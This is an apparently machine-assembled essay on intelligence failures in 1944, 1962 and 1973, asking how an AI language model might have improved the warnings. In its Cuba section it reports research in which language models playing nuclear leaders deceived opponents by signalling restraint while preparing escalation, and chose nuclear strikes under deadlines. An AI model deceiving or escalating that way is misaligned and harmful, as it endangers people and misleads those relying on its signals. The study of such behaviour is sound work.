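In the 1940s, Pogue's assistant did roughly what a language model would do with such a file, but he and Pogue already knew how the offensive had ended. The following is inference about a model that had all the reports, including the decrypts, but did not know the outcome.

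An AI model's greatest advantage would have been its independence from the quarrels between headquarters. Dickson and Sibert were rivals, and Williams had a low opinion of Eisenhower's intelligence chief. It could have combined their reports and tested the harmless explanations against them. If new units were replacing old ones, for example, the old ones should have turned up elsewhere.

AI-assisted analysis could also have cast doubt on Williams's assumption about who was in charge. Hitler had personally halted an armoured division in June, and Oshima had heard of the planned offensive from Hitler himself. If Hitler was making the decisions, Williams's own reasoning implied an attack before Christmas.

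By about 12 December, a model asked whether the Germans would attack or defend would probably have rated some kind of attack as more likely than not. Predicting the location would have been harder. The visible forces were near Cologne, and a limited attack around Aachen made more military sense, as Rundstedt himself believed. The requests for reconnaissance of the Meuse suggested a larger offensive, but a model might still have put the chance of an attack in the Ardennes at only about one in four.

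Even that would have justified more patrols and perhaps a reserve behind the thin line, and Patton had already shown that a commander could prepare for such a possibility without cancelling his own plans. However, few people had clearance to read Ultra, so a model at corps headquarters would have worked from the patrol reports alone. A model that summarized only the decrypts would have missed whatever they left out.

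### When the model is the trusted channel

Analysts could come to rely on a model that gave good warnings for months, as Allied analysts had relied on Ultra. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's mistaken advice *automation bias* and the tendency to reject its good advice *algorithm aversion*.

Untrained users can be very susceptible to automation bias. OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026) summarizes a French and Italian study in which people received flawed answers from an AI. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence more than doubled, and the share willing to admit ignorance fell from 44% to 3%.

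Soldiers seem to be more careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that US Army cadets at West Point were less prone to automation bias than the general public. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to trust a mistaken chatbot. In two experiments described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the system's advice made them less averse and more thoughtful.

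These results are encouraging, but they concern advice that a person can see and question. Allied officers drew the wrong conclusion from the absence of a message from a source they had learned to trust through months of success. An experiment closer to the 1944 case would give analysts a reliable model for several months, cut off one of its sources without telling them, and record whether they went back to the patrol reports.

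Individual caution may also make little difference once an organization's habits are set. *What is Human in Judgment* warns that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Staffs in 1944 needed no such instruction because they had already let their other skills lapse.

Fluent writing adds to the danger. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Sibert's reports needed a professional writer to have that effect. He told Pogue that nobody was reading them, so his headquarters had Ralph Ingersoll, a well-known editorial writer, liven them up. The last report before the attack opened with "The enemy has had it."

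## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October and imposed a quarantine on shipments of offensive weapons to the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to terms that ended the crisis, and his troops began to dismantle the bases.

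Twenty-five days before the flight, the American intelligence agencies had jointly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. The analysts were reassured by the lack of precedent, because as far as they knew Moscow had never stationed missiles of this kind outside its own territory. Allied staffs in 1944 had been similarly reassured by a lack of intercepted orders.

### How the Soviets hid the missiles

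The Soviet operation was code-named Anadyr, after a river and a bomber base in the far north-east of the Soviet Union. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reports that planners chose the name to suggest an Arctic exercise, and that many units received skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. One general in Cuba asked a colleague why his kit included winter clothing.

Only five officers did the early planning. They wrote the plan by hand, and couriers carried every message about it, so American codebreakers had nothing to intercept. Before sailing, each ship's captain opened a sealed envelope and found a smaller one inside, which named a Cuban port and could be opened only at set coordinates in the Atlantic. Crews hid weapons behind planks and metal sheets and parked tractors and harvesters on deck, while the soldiers stayed below at 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more.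 By late October about 41,900 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, four times as many as American intelligence thought.

Soviet officials could not hide the extra shipping, so they gave an innocent explanation for it. On 4 September the ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, assured the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, that no surface-to-surface missiles would go to Cuba. A week later the state news agency announced that the Soviet Union had no need to put nuclear weapons there. The foreign minister was still giving similar assurances on 18 October, four days after the U-2 had photographed the sites. This was misleading deception, and it followed Magruder's principle by reinforcing what most American officials already believed, that the Soviets were arming Cuba for its own defence.

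Hansen also writes that Soviet and Cuban planners leaked accurate information about the deployment through Cuban exile groups that the CIA did not trust. Cuban intelligence had intercepted some 17,000 letters that mentioned Soviet troops or missiles, and in late September it let them go on to Miami. The account of the letters comes from a single former Cuban intelligence officer, who may have exaggerated their effect. The exiles' reports already had little credibility. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written a month after the missiles were discovered, notes that intelligence agencies had received several hundred reports of Soviet weapons and missile sites in Cuba before August 1960, though the Soviets had not yet supplied any weapons by then.

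### How long the U-2s missed the sites

On 29 August a U-2 spy plane found batteries of SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba. An SA-2 had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. Within the next two weeks, one U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace and China shot down another. Secretary of State Dean Rusk therefore opposed long flights over Cuba at a White House meeting on 10 September. The CIA settled for four missions, two offshore and two over small parts of the island. It also cancelled flights whenever forecasters expected more than 25% cloud cover, so the autumn weather delayed the missions.

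Historians call the result the photo gap, but they give different lengths for it. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, counts 45 days without photographs of the area around San Cristóbal, where the U-2 found the first site. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, gives 38 days, and Coffey, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*, rounds the gap to six weeks.

Both exact figures match the calendar. There were 45 full days between the flights of 29 August and 14 October, and 38 between 5 September, the date of the last long flight over Cuba, and 14 October. Brenner is wrong to say that no U-2 flew over Cuba in those 38 days. Short crossings continued, but none went near San Cristóbal.

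Much of the gap did no harm. Lehman calculated that photographs could not have shown missile equipment there before 17 September, so the restrictions delayed the discovery by at most four weeks. The restrictions also do little to excuse the estimate, which the agencies approved on 19 September. Even without them, there would have been only two days to photograph the equipment, and the interpreters would have needed part of that time to develop and read the film.

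### The estimate of 19 September

The estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), is usually known by its number, SNIE 85-3-62. Analysts under Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, drafted it, and the heads of the other intelligence agencies approved it without dissent. The argument had three steps:

1. The Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for political reasons, so the purpose of the build-up was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack.
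2. An offensive base might provoke that very attack, and the Soviets evidently knew this.
3. Medium-range missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but stationing them in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and much riskier than anything Moscow had yet tried.

The analysts did consider that the Soviet Union might put missiles in Cuba. In passages that Lehman quotes, they wrote that such missiles could make up for the small number of long-range missiles in the Soviet Union, and that the possibility needed careful examination. But they rated a submarine base as more likely. That same month, Soviet planners dropped the submarines from Operation Anadyr, partly because the submarines might alarm Washington.

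Lehman found that the analysts had misjudged the pace of the build-up because they were thinking of the slow Soviet arms programmes for Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, in which local crews trained before the weapons arrived. There was already good evidence that equipment was reaching Cuba much faster and that Soviet troops were probably manning it. Soviet practice had also changed in Indonesia by August, when Soviet crews took six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command during the dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea.

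### McCone's inference from the air defences

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his analysts and argued with them by cable from the French Riviera, where he spent most of September on honeymoon. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the exchange.

In the cable published as *Telegram 19372 to McCone, September 10*, McCone wrote that he found such extensive and costly SA-2 defences hard to explain, since they seemed to exceed what most Soviet satellites received. He thought their purpose might be to keep American aircraft away while the Soviets installed medium-range missiles. The board replied the next day that other explanations were more reasonable.

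On 10 August, before anyone had found the SA-2s, he also told colleagues that Moscow could justify missiles in Cuba by pointing to American ones in Italy and Turkey. On 16 September, in *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), he drew on his visits to American missile bases in Britain and Italy to imagine how the Soviets could make a unit operational within hours of clearing a site. On 20 September he objected to the finished estimate because he thought a Cuban base would give the Soviets such a good bargaining position that they "might take unexpected risks" to get it.

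Kent's staff had asked what the Soviets usually did, while McCone asked what they would gain and why they were paying for these particular weapons. Both relied on a kind of mirror-imaging. Kent's staff assumed that the Soviets would fear what Americans would fear, and McCone assumed that they might do what the Americans had done.

McCone was partly right by luck. According to Holland, the Soviets installed the SA-2s to protect the ballistic missiles from air attack, and Khrushchev trusted camouflage to hide the ballistic missiles from cameras. The SA-2s were also weaker evidence than McCone supposed, because the Soviets had been supplying them to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, where there were no ballistic missiles to guard. On 1 August the CIA had forecast that Cuba might get them too.

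### Kent's defence and the replies to it

In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), an article for the CIA's then secret journal, Kent admitted that the estimate was wrong but defended the reasoning. His first argument was that his staff had no direct evidence. The CIA's inspector general later found that, of more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground over six months, eight could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts reconsider, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

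Kent's second argument was that Khrushchev had blundered. "We missed the Soviet decision", he wrote, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." The analysts had expected a strong American reaction and assumed that Moscow expected one too. Kennedy did react strongly, and Khrushchev backed down, so Kent felt that events had partly vindicated the estimate.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that Kent's imagined Soviet leader was really a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian and understood American public opinion. The analysts assumed Moscow knew how angry Americans were about Castro's revolution, and nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone tested this assumption. Smith adds that they seem to have missed Khrushchev's plan, which relied on the United States not daring to attack once the missiles were operational.

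Smith's second point is a more serious criticism of the estimate than his first. The analysts had weighed the risk of building a base that the Americans would see under construction. If Khrushchev believed he could keep it secret until it was ready, he would have seen much less risk, and could have sent the missiles even if he was as cautious as the analysts thought. Soviet secrecy therefore affected Moscow's calculation as well as the evidence available in Washington.

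Coffey doubts that Kent read even American policy correctly. Kennedy ended the crisis by publicly promising not to invade Cuba and secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev lost his base in Cuba but gained these two promises from a gamble that Kent could not make sense of even afterwards.

Kent was right that nobody could have declared the missiles probable on 19 September, but he was less convincing about the alternatives. He dismissed worst-case estimates because readers would tire of false alarms, and lists of possibilities because planners could not use them. A numerical estimate would have avoided both problems. It could have called the missiles unlikely, put the chance at one in five, and specified which photographs would settle the question.

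### How much a lack of precedents proves

Lehman's review names four earlier Soviet arms programmes, for Egypt, Iraq, Indonesia and Cuba itself from 1960 to 1962. Suppose each was an opportunity to send medium-range missiles, and Moscow took none of them. How high could the true rate *p* still be? The chance of four refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

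(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

A country that has refused to send missiles four times could still be one that sends them about half the time. An analyst would need 59 refusals to bring the upper bound on that rate below 5%.

For a single best guess, the mathematician Laplace proposed a rule that treats every possible rate as equally likely beforehand. After *s* cases in *n* opportunities, the probability of a case next time is:

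(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 1/6

That is about 17%, which is still unlikely but far too high to ignore for nuclear missiles. Stalin's belief that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking was based on a similarly short list.

Kent could fairly object that his staff did more than count precedents. They also knew how cautiously Soviet leaders had behaved in other Cold War crises, and Cuba was a more dangerous place for missiles than Iraq. But Cuba's location also made missiles there more valuable, so the four programmes are a poor guide and could make a deployment seem either more or less likely than it was.

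The list was also incomplete. The analysts wrote that the Soviets had not installed such weapons even in their satellite states. But according to *Contemporary History*, an article on the episode, two Soviet missile batteries began moving to East Germany in December 1958, and nuclear warheads for their R-5M missiles followed in April 1959. American intelligence had a hint of this, according to a news article archived by News Sniffer, which describes a secret CIA report from August 1960 on a possible missile base in East Germany.

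Adding East Germany as a fifth opportunity gives one case in five, for which Laplace's rule gives 2/7, or 29%. If the analyst also added six Soviet allies that received no missiles, the estimate would fall to 2/13, or 15%. The choice of what to count affects the estimate about as much as the one fact the analysts got wrong.

McCone's evidence raises the starting estimate of 1 in 6, or odds of 1 to 5. If the SA-2s were one and a half times as probable with missiles coming as they were otherwise, which allows for other countries having them, the chance of missiles rises to 23%. If they were three times as probable, as McCone might have argued from their number and cost, it rises to 38%. These ratios are invented, but even the higher one leaves the missiles less likely than not. Kent and McCone were really arguing about whether a risk of this size justified sending a U-2. The CIA's expert later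 put the chance of losing one over Cuba at 1 in 6.

### How models predict other people's choices

Brenner, who doubts that AI can prevent intelligence surprises, argues that a system trained only on historical data would tend to repeat the analysts' mistake. This is plausible, but a language model's training data covers much more history than four arms programmes, including many leaders who took risks their opponents thought absurd. Whether the model would apply those examples to Khrushchev depends on how it predicts behaviour.

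One experiment supports Brenner. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, a paper by Ryan Liu and colleagues for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared models' predictions with a large set of people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would pick the option with the higher average payoff more consistently than they really did. The paper also found that people make much the same assumption when they interpret each other's choices.

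A model with this tendency might well have shared Kent's disbelief. But the models were tested on ordinary people's choices between gambles with known payoffs. Khrushchev's error, if he made one, was about how Americans would respond, and a model that predicts lottery choices badly could still reason well about that. The models tested also date from 2024 and are several generations old.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied somewhat newer models in a setting more like the Cuban crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

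The models used this freedom to deceive, for example by signalling restraint while preparing to escalate. They also reasoned about what their opponents believed and whether mismatched signals were deliberate. So they could come up with the idea that analysts needed for the September estimate, that a government might promise one thing and do another. But this is easier in a game with separate boxes for signals and actions than in a report on shipping, where nothing prompts the idea.

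GPT-5.2's record also shows that precedents can mislead. It seemed passive in games without a deadline and won none of them, but in games with a deadline it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75%. Anyone who had studied only the games without a deadline would have predicted caution in the others, much as Kent's staff predicted caution from the Soviets.

No model in Payne's games, however, chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. A model that expected Khrushchev to act as it did in the games might have foreseen the missiles in September but failed in October to foresee their removal. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Their behavior depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario, and the models could not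 represent meaningful differences between opponents.

### Which argument a model would have produced

The following analysis is inference. No experiment has given the September file to a model that had not already learned the outcome, and every current model's training data covers the Cuban missile crisis.

If an analyst had asked a model for the purpose of the Soviet build-up, it would most likely have reached the same conclusion as Kent's estimate. The file supported that conclusion with the August forecast of defensive aid, years of false missile reports, Soviet public assurances, and evidence of SA-2s like those in other countries. Like Kent's staff, the model would probably have mentioned ballistic missiles as a remote possibility. If asked for a number, it might have put the chance at 10% to 20%.

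A different question would have brought out McCone's argument: "What purposes could each of these weapons serve, and what should we expect to see next for each purpose?" A model could have identified the pace of the deliveries and the presence of Soviet crews as a poor fit for ordinary military aid. It might have raised its estimate to 25–40%. It could have listed signs that would distinguish the explanations, such as new roads, cleared land and large concrete slabs near the SA-2 batteries.

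An analyst could also have told the model to play Khrushchev, who had too few long-range missiles at home and faced American ones in Turkey. Payne's results suggest it would readily have proposed a secret deployment. Kent had seen a team of ex-Communists try this kind of exercise, and thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered their solutions. His objection applies to a model too. The exercise is useful for finding possibilities, but a model's choice of missiles while playing Khrushchev is weak evidence of how likely the real Khrushchev was to choose them.

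Smith's criticism suggests that a better prompt would ask which assumption would overturn the conclusion if it were false. A capable model would have had a good chance of answering that the estimate depended on Moscow expecting the Americans to discover the missiles in time. That answer requires no special insight into Khrushchev, and it directly raises the question of whether the U-2s were photographing the right places.

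The analyst should have run these prompts on the files for Indonesia and Iraq before trusting any of them. Those countries were also receiving SA-2s, so McCone's question might have produced warnings of ballistic missiles there too. If it had, the warning about Cuba would have deserved less weight.

Even a good estimate might not have changed the flights. Lehman found no evidence that anyone used the estimate to argue against them, and Rusk objected because of the political damage that losing an aircraft would cause. On 20 September, Marshall Carter, who ran the CIA in McCone's absence, asked for the restrictions to be reconsidered, and Rusk put him off. The equipment was already at San Cristóbal by then, and an estimate that put the chance of missiles at one in four would have strengthened Carter's case.

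But the drafters of an intelligence estimate could have left that number out. Coffey reports that Kent asked the drafters of a key estimate whether they agreed with McCone. None did, and they omitted his view. McCone could take his view to the president himself when he came home, and he kept pressing until he got the flight over western Cuba.

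## The Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. On the Golan Heights, five Syrian divisions with 1,400 tanks struck two Israeli brigades with 177. Five Egyptian infantry divisions began crossing the Suez Canal, where they faced about 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts. Israel recovered and won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died. These figures come from *Enigma*, Bruce Riedel's Brookings account of the intelligence failure.

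Four-fifths of the Israeli army were reservists, who needed at least two days to mobilize and reach the front. Military intelligence had promised in 1972 that it could probably give five or six days' warning, but in 1973 it gave less than ten hours.

The Israeli estimate of 5 October 1973 left out the view of most of the specialists who worked on Egypt and Syria, whereas the 1962 US estimate on Cuba had omitted that of one man, John McCone.

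### The conception

The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed the failure first on what Israelis called "the conception". It had two parts:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force.
2. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

The word *conception* has since come to mean any settled set of assumptions through which an organization interprets an adversary.

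The second part was true, since Syria did wait for Egypt, but it made the whole estimate depend on the first. Analysts who felt sure Egypt was not ready could dismiss almost anything they saw in Syria.

The first part came from a very good source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's President Nasser. He volunteered to work for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in about 1969. He stayed close to power under Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, and handed over the Egyptian army's order of battle and its plans for crossing the canal. According to Marwan, Sadat would not fight without long-range bombers to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to threaten Tel Aviv. The conception therefore began as a report of what Egypt's leaders actually thought, while Stalin had no such report to support his theory of an ultimatum.

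Its predictions also seemed accurate. Sadat called 1971 the "year of decisions", but it passed without a war. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, writes that Sadat "cried wolf" many times in the two years before the attack.

### What Sadat changed

During 1972 Sadat stopped waiting for the bombers and settled on a limited war. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip a few miles deep, where Soviet-supplied anti-aircraft missiles could protect it from Israeli aircraft. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains that holding the ground for a few days would be enough if it made the superpowers intervene and force negotiations, so Egypt could achieve its aim even if it lost the battle.

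According to Riedel, Marwan told Mossad about this change some time after April 1973. Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, later said he had passed the information on, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. In August the Soviet Union delivered Scuds to Egypt, so one of the original conditions was being met just as Sadat stopped insisting on them.

Israeli leaders had discussed a "small war" that Egypt might start in coordination with Syria, according to consultation minutes in Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. But analysts never treated the idea as a second hypothesis against which to test new reports.

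Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Western analysts could not take seriously the idea of starting an unwinnable war to restore self-respect. Sadat similarly told Americans that they had forgotten to feed psychology into their computers, and so the computers misled them. Rezk (2017) disagrees in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*. She finds that British and American analysts understood Sadat's intentions remarkably well, including the value to him of a limited victory, but misjudged what the Egyptian army could do.

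Her evidence is good for London and Washington, but the two errors are hard to separate. A limited war makes sense only if the army can cross the canal and stay on the other side. Anyone who thought the Egyptian army couldn't do that would naturally treat Sadat's threats as a bargaining tactic, however well they understood his motives.

### An exercise as cover

The Egyptian press announced an exercise called Tahrir 41, to run along the canal from 1 to 7 October. The exercise allowed Egypt to call up reserves, cancel leave and move ammunition to the front openly. Egypt had held similar exercises before, so Israeli analysts had a ready explanation for this activity.

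Very few Egyptian troops knew in advance that they were going to war. Israel later questioned some 4,000 prisoners and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th. About 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. As with the German soldiers of 1941, an informant in an ordinary unit would have sincerely reported that the preparations were an exercise.

Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, lists other deception measures. Egypt welcomed Kissinger's peace initiatives in September. A Lebanese newspaper carried planted stories about Soviet equipment decaying near the canal. Syria dug in its tanks as if to defend against an attack. Shlaim also includes the seizure of Soviet Jewish emigrants on a train in Austria. It led Prime Minister Golda Meir to travel from Strasbourg to Vienna before returning home on 2 October. A group under Syrian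 control seized the emigrants, but Riedel says only that the seizure may have been a diversion.

This was misleading deception, and it closely followed Magruder's principle. The Arab states only needed Israel to keep believing that they were too weak to fight.

### Two weeks of warnings

On 24 September, Yitzhak Hofi, who commanded Israel's northern front, told the general staff that new Syrian missile batteries had made the Golan dangerous and left little chance of a timely warning.

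The next evening King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv. He told Meir that a very sensitive source in Syria had reported that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Asked whether Egypt would join in, he said he thought the two countries would cooperate, but he gave no date. Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev, dismissed the warning as vague and probably guesswork. Zussia Keniezer, the analyst for Jordan, had listened from a back room and told Shalev that the king meant war with both countries, but Shalev called Keniezer an alarmist.

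On 30 September the CIA passed on a fuller warning from Hussein that three infantry and two armoured divisions were ready to attack at twilight. The Israelis told the CIA not to worry.

Meir met her advisers on 3 October. Aerial photographs of the Golan front showed 850 Syrian tanks in forward positions, up from 250 during a war scare that May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. Shalev explained this too, saying that Syria must be afraid of an Israeli attack because Israeli pilots had shot down 13 Syrian fighters on 13 September. *Israel* (1974), a longer set of extracts from the Agranat report, records that nobody present disagreed when Shalev called war unlikely. Meir shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

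The evidence that least fitted Israel's view that war was unlikely came on the night of 4 October and the following day, when the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of both Egypt and Syria. Israel also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow said that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him because he could not explain it. Sadat had expelled Soviet advisers in July 1972, so another quarrel might have explained the departures from Cairo, but it would hardly have explained departures from Damascus at the same time. Israeli intelligence still rated the chance of war as "low probability".

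Early on 5 October, Marwan telephoned Mossad's London station with the code word for war, and Zamir flew to meet him. Marwan did not have the exact time of the attack. He inferred it from news that Egypt's airline was moving its planes to Libya and from the war plans, which set the attack within a day of that move, at six in the evening. According to the telegram published in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, both armies would attack on Saturday 6 October, towards evening. The telegram reached Meir's staff before dawn that day, and the estimated likelihood of war jumped from low to near certain. Egypt and Syria had compromised on an earlier hour, however, and attacked at two in the afternoon.

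Marwan was probably a genuine source. Most experts who have studied the evidence think so, and repeated Mossad reviews reached the same conclusion. Zeira came to believe that Marwan was a double agent who had planted the conception and then warned too late. Marwan's record does resemble Garbo's in one respect, since his most important accurate warning left little time to act. But he had also reported that Sadat was relaxing his conditions for war, and in early September that Sadat planned to attack "very soon". A controlled agent sent to protect the conception would have had no reason to send reports that undermined it.

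### Five analysts out of six

At ten in the morning on 5 October, military intelligence finished a 43-paragraph review of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Most of it listed signs of an imminent attack. But in paragraph 40 the directorate wrote that, to the best of its judgement, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so the probability that Egypt intended to resume fighting was low.

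Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, found that by then five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria considered war certain or highly likely. None of the ministers or commanders who received the review knew this. *The Hidden Factors that Turned the Tide* (Bar-Joseph and Yossef, 2014) adds that leaders did not realize how far the estimate understated the warning signs.

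The dissenters had no other route to the cabinet. Military intelligence was the only body in Israel that produced estimates, and Mossad could collect information but had no authority to challenge the army's analysis. Mossad's director did not attend the meeting of 3 October. Secrecy also kept information from other doubters. The intelligence officer of the northern command, who read the Syrian deployment as preparation for war, had not heard about Hussein's visit.

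Zeira also had special eavesdropping systems, which he regarded as insurance against the analysts being wrong. By most accounts he refused to use them until a few days before the war, and then ran them for only a few hours, though he disputed this. They picked up nothing unusual. Ministers who thought the systems had been on all along found this reassuring, as Allied staffs had found the lack of warning from Ultra in 1944.

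### What the Americans had

The United States had no stake in Zeira's reputation and held much of the same evidence. According to Penney, a CIA report from mid-September described the Syrian movements as war preparations disguised as training, and said that Egypt and Syria had planned a joint operation using that disguise to move their forces. The CIA therefore had a description of the cover story two weeks before the exercise began. A report of 29 September said that Syrian brigade commanders already had their orders.

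The official American post-mortem that December called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" and the conclusions "starkly wrong", but conceded that the evidence had not been conclusive. One Syrian officer, for example, had told the CIA that the build-up was defensive. Some of the evidence was also hard to use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sent analysts reports that Keeley (2023) describes as probably truly "raw" and difficult to combine. An NSA intern concluded that war was coming and briefed a sceptical CIA on 4 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

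American analysts found it difficult to contradict Israel about its own security. Ray Cline, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, said after the war broke out that "we were brainwashed by the Israelis who brainwashed themselves". Both governments thought war was unlikely, but the United States was largely repeating Israel's assessment, a case of single-source dependence between allies.

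Cline's own bureau had done better. On 31 May, in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2013) later published, the bureau judged it a "better than even bet" that Egypt would start a war by autumn, to draw in the big powers and recover the Sinai. The State Department's Middle East office disagreed, and they were still arguing when the war began. The post-mortem called the memorandum a "case of wisdom lost".

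Such phrases are easier to write in hindsight. Shlaim criticizes the Agranat report for this, and thinks it paid too little attention to the signs that no attack was coming.

### The cost of a false alarm

Israel had already acted on a warning that year. In April Marwan reported that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Military intelligence thought an attack very unlikely, but the army called up some reserves and moved a few units forward. No attack came. Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026) says the mobilization cost millions, embarrassed the government and damaged the credibility of later warnings.

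On 3 October Shalev reminded Meir that his directorate had been right in May. That was weaker evidence than it sounded, because an office that always rates the risk of war as low will be right in every month without a war. The May warning also may not have been false. Penney notes that American officials thought negotiations had averted an attack. Much of the Egyptian artillery and bridging equipment stayed at the front when the exercise ended that month.

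Whether to pay for another mobilization did not depend on whether war was likely. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the attack came. With *p* as the probability of attack, the precaution is worth taking when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a partial mobilization costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of losses if an attack came. It is worth ordering whenever the chance of attack exceeds 2%. A full mobilization might cost $100 million and prevent $1.5 billion of losses. The extra $80 million would save another $500 million, so full mobilization becomes the better choice when the chance of attack exceeds 16%.

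The phrase "low probability" was too vague to guide the decision, because one analyst might use it for a 1% chance and another for 10%. Based on these invented sums, Israel should have done nothing at 1% and called up part of its reserves at 10%.

The rule also implies that a sensible government will have many false alarms. If it partly mobilizes whenever the chance of attack is 5%, it will be wrong 19 times out of 20. It will spend $400 million on the twenty alarms and save $1 billion in the one real attack. The policy saves money overall, but the officials who run it will look foolish nearly every time.

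Both inputs are open to dispute. *C* should include lost credibility and the risk that the enemy mistakes a mobilization for an attack. *L* should include only losses that the precaution would prevent. The Algemeiner's *The Yom Kippur War* (2020) cites Jackie Even, a deputy division commander in the Sinai, whose account suggests that the first battles there might have gone no better with full warning and deployment. If so, the threshold for the canal front was higher than the figures above imply.

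On the Golan, a modest precaution clearly did help. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, also thought war unlikely, but after Hussein's visit he began sending a second armoured brigade there. Riedel credits this with saving the Israeli position. The Agranat Commission similarly found that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of that week, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

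A state can also take this lesson too far. *The Negative and the Print* argues that the trauma of 1973 led Israel to exaggerate later threats, up to its war with Iran in 2026. A causal chain across five decades is hard to establish, but the case for a low threshold for defensive measures does not extend to attacks.

### What a machine could have added

Researchers have since simulated the 1973 case with a GPT model, but the assessment here is inferred from the documentary record. A language model would probably have accepted the conception at first, because it rested on excellent documents, and a model trained on the directorate's own reports might have learned it from them. Its advantage would have come later, in detecting when the reasons for the conception stopped being true.

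Shlaim's first safeguard against such failures is to state assumptions so explicitly that a conflict with new evidence cannot pass unnoticed. People seldom keep this up for long, but a model could have checked every incoming report against a written list:

| Assumption | Conflicting report |
|---|---|
| Egypt lacks long-range aircraft | April: Marwan says Libyan and Algerian aircraft are on their way |
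| Egypt lacks missiles that can reach Tel Aviv | August: Scuds arrive |
| Sadat will wait for both | After April: Marwan says anti-aircraft missiles will do |
| The canal build-up is an exercise | May: guns and bridges stay forward. October: Soviet families leave |
| Syria fears an Israeli attack | September: Hussein's source reports attack positions |

Analysts had a separate explanation for most of these reports. The list would have shown how many such explanations the conception now depended on, and that Marwan, its main source, no longer supported it.

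Even if a model still rated the conception as probably correct, its estimates could have justified a mobilization. Suppose it put the chance of war at 5% at the start of October, or odds of 1 to 19. If the Syrian deployment was twice as probable with war coming as without, the odds would have risen to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%, which was enough for a partial mobilization under the figures above. If the Soviet evacuation was five times as probable with war coming as without, the odds would have risen again to 10 to 19, or 34%, which was enough for a full mobilization. Israel would then have had a full day more to mobilize than it did.

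Preserving dissent would have been technically simpler. A model could have collected a probability estimate from each of the six analysts before their chief gave his, and printed all six above the conclusion. It could also have listed which collection systems were switched on. Either the estimates or the list could have alarmed ministers, even without a better analysis of Egypt.

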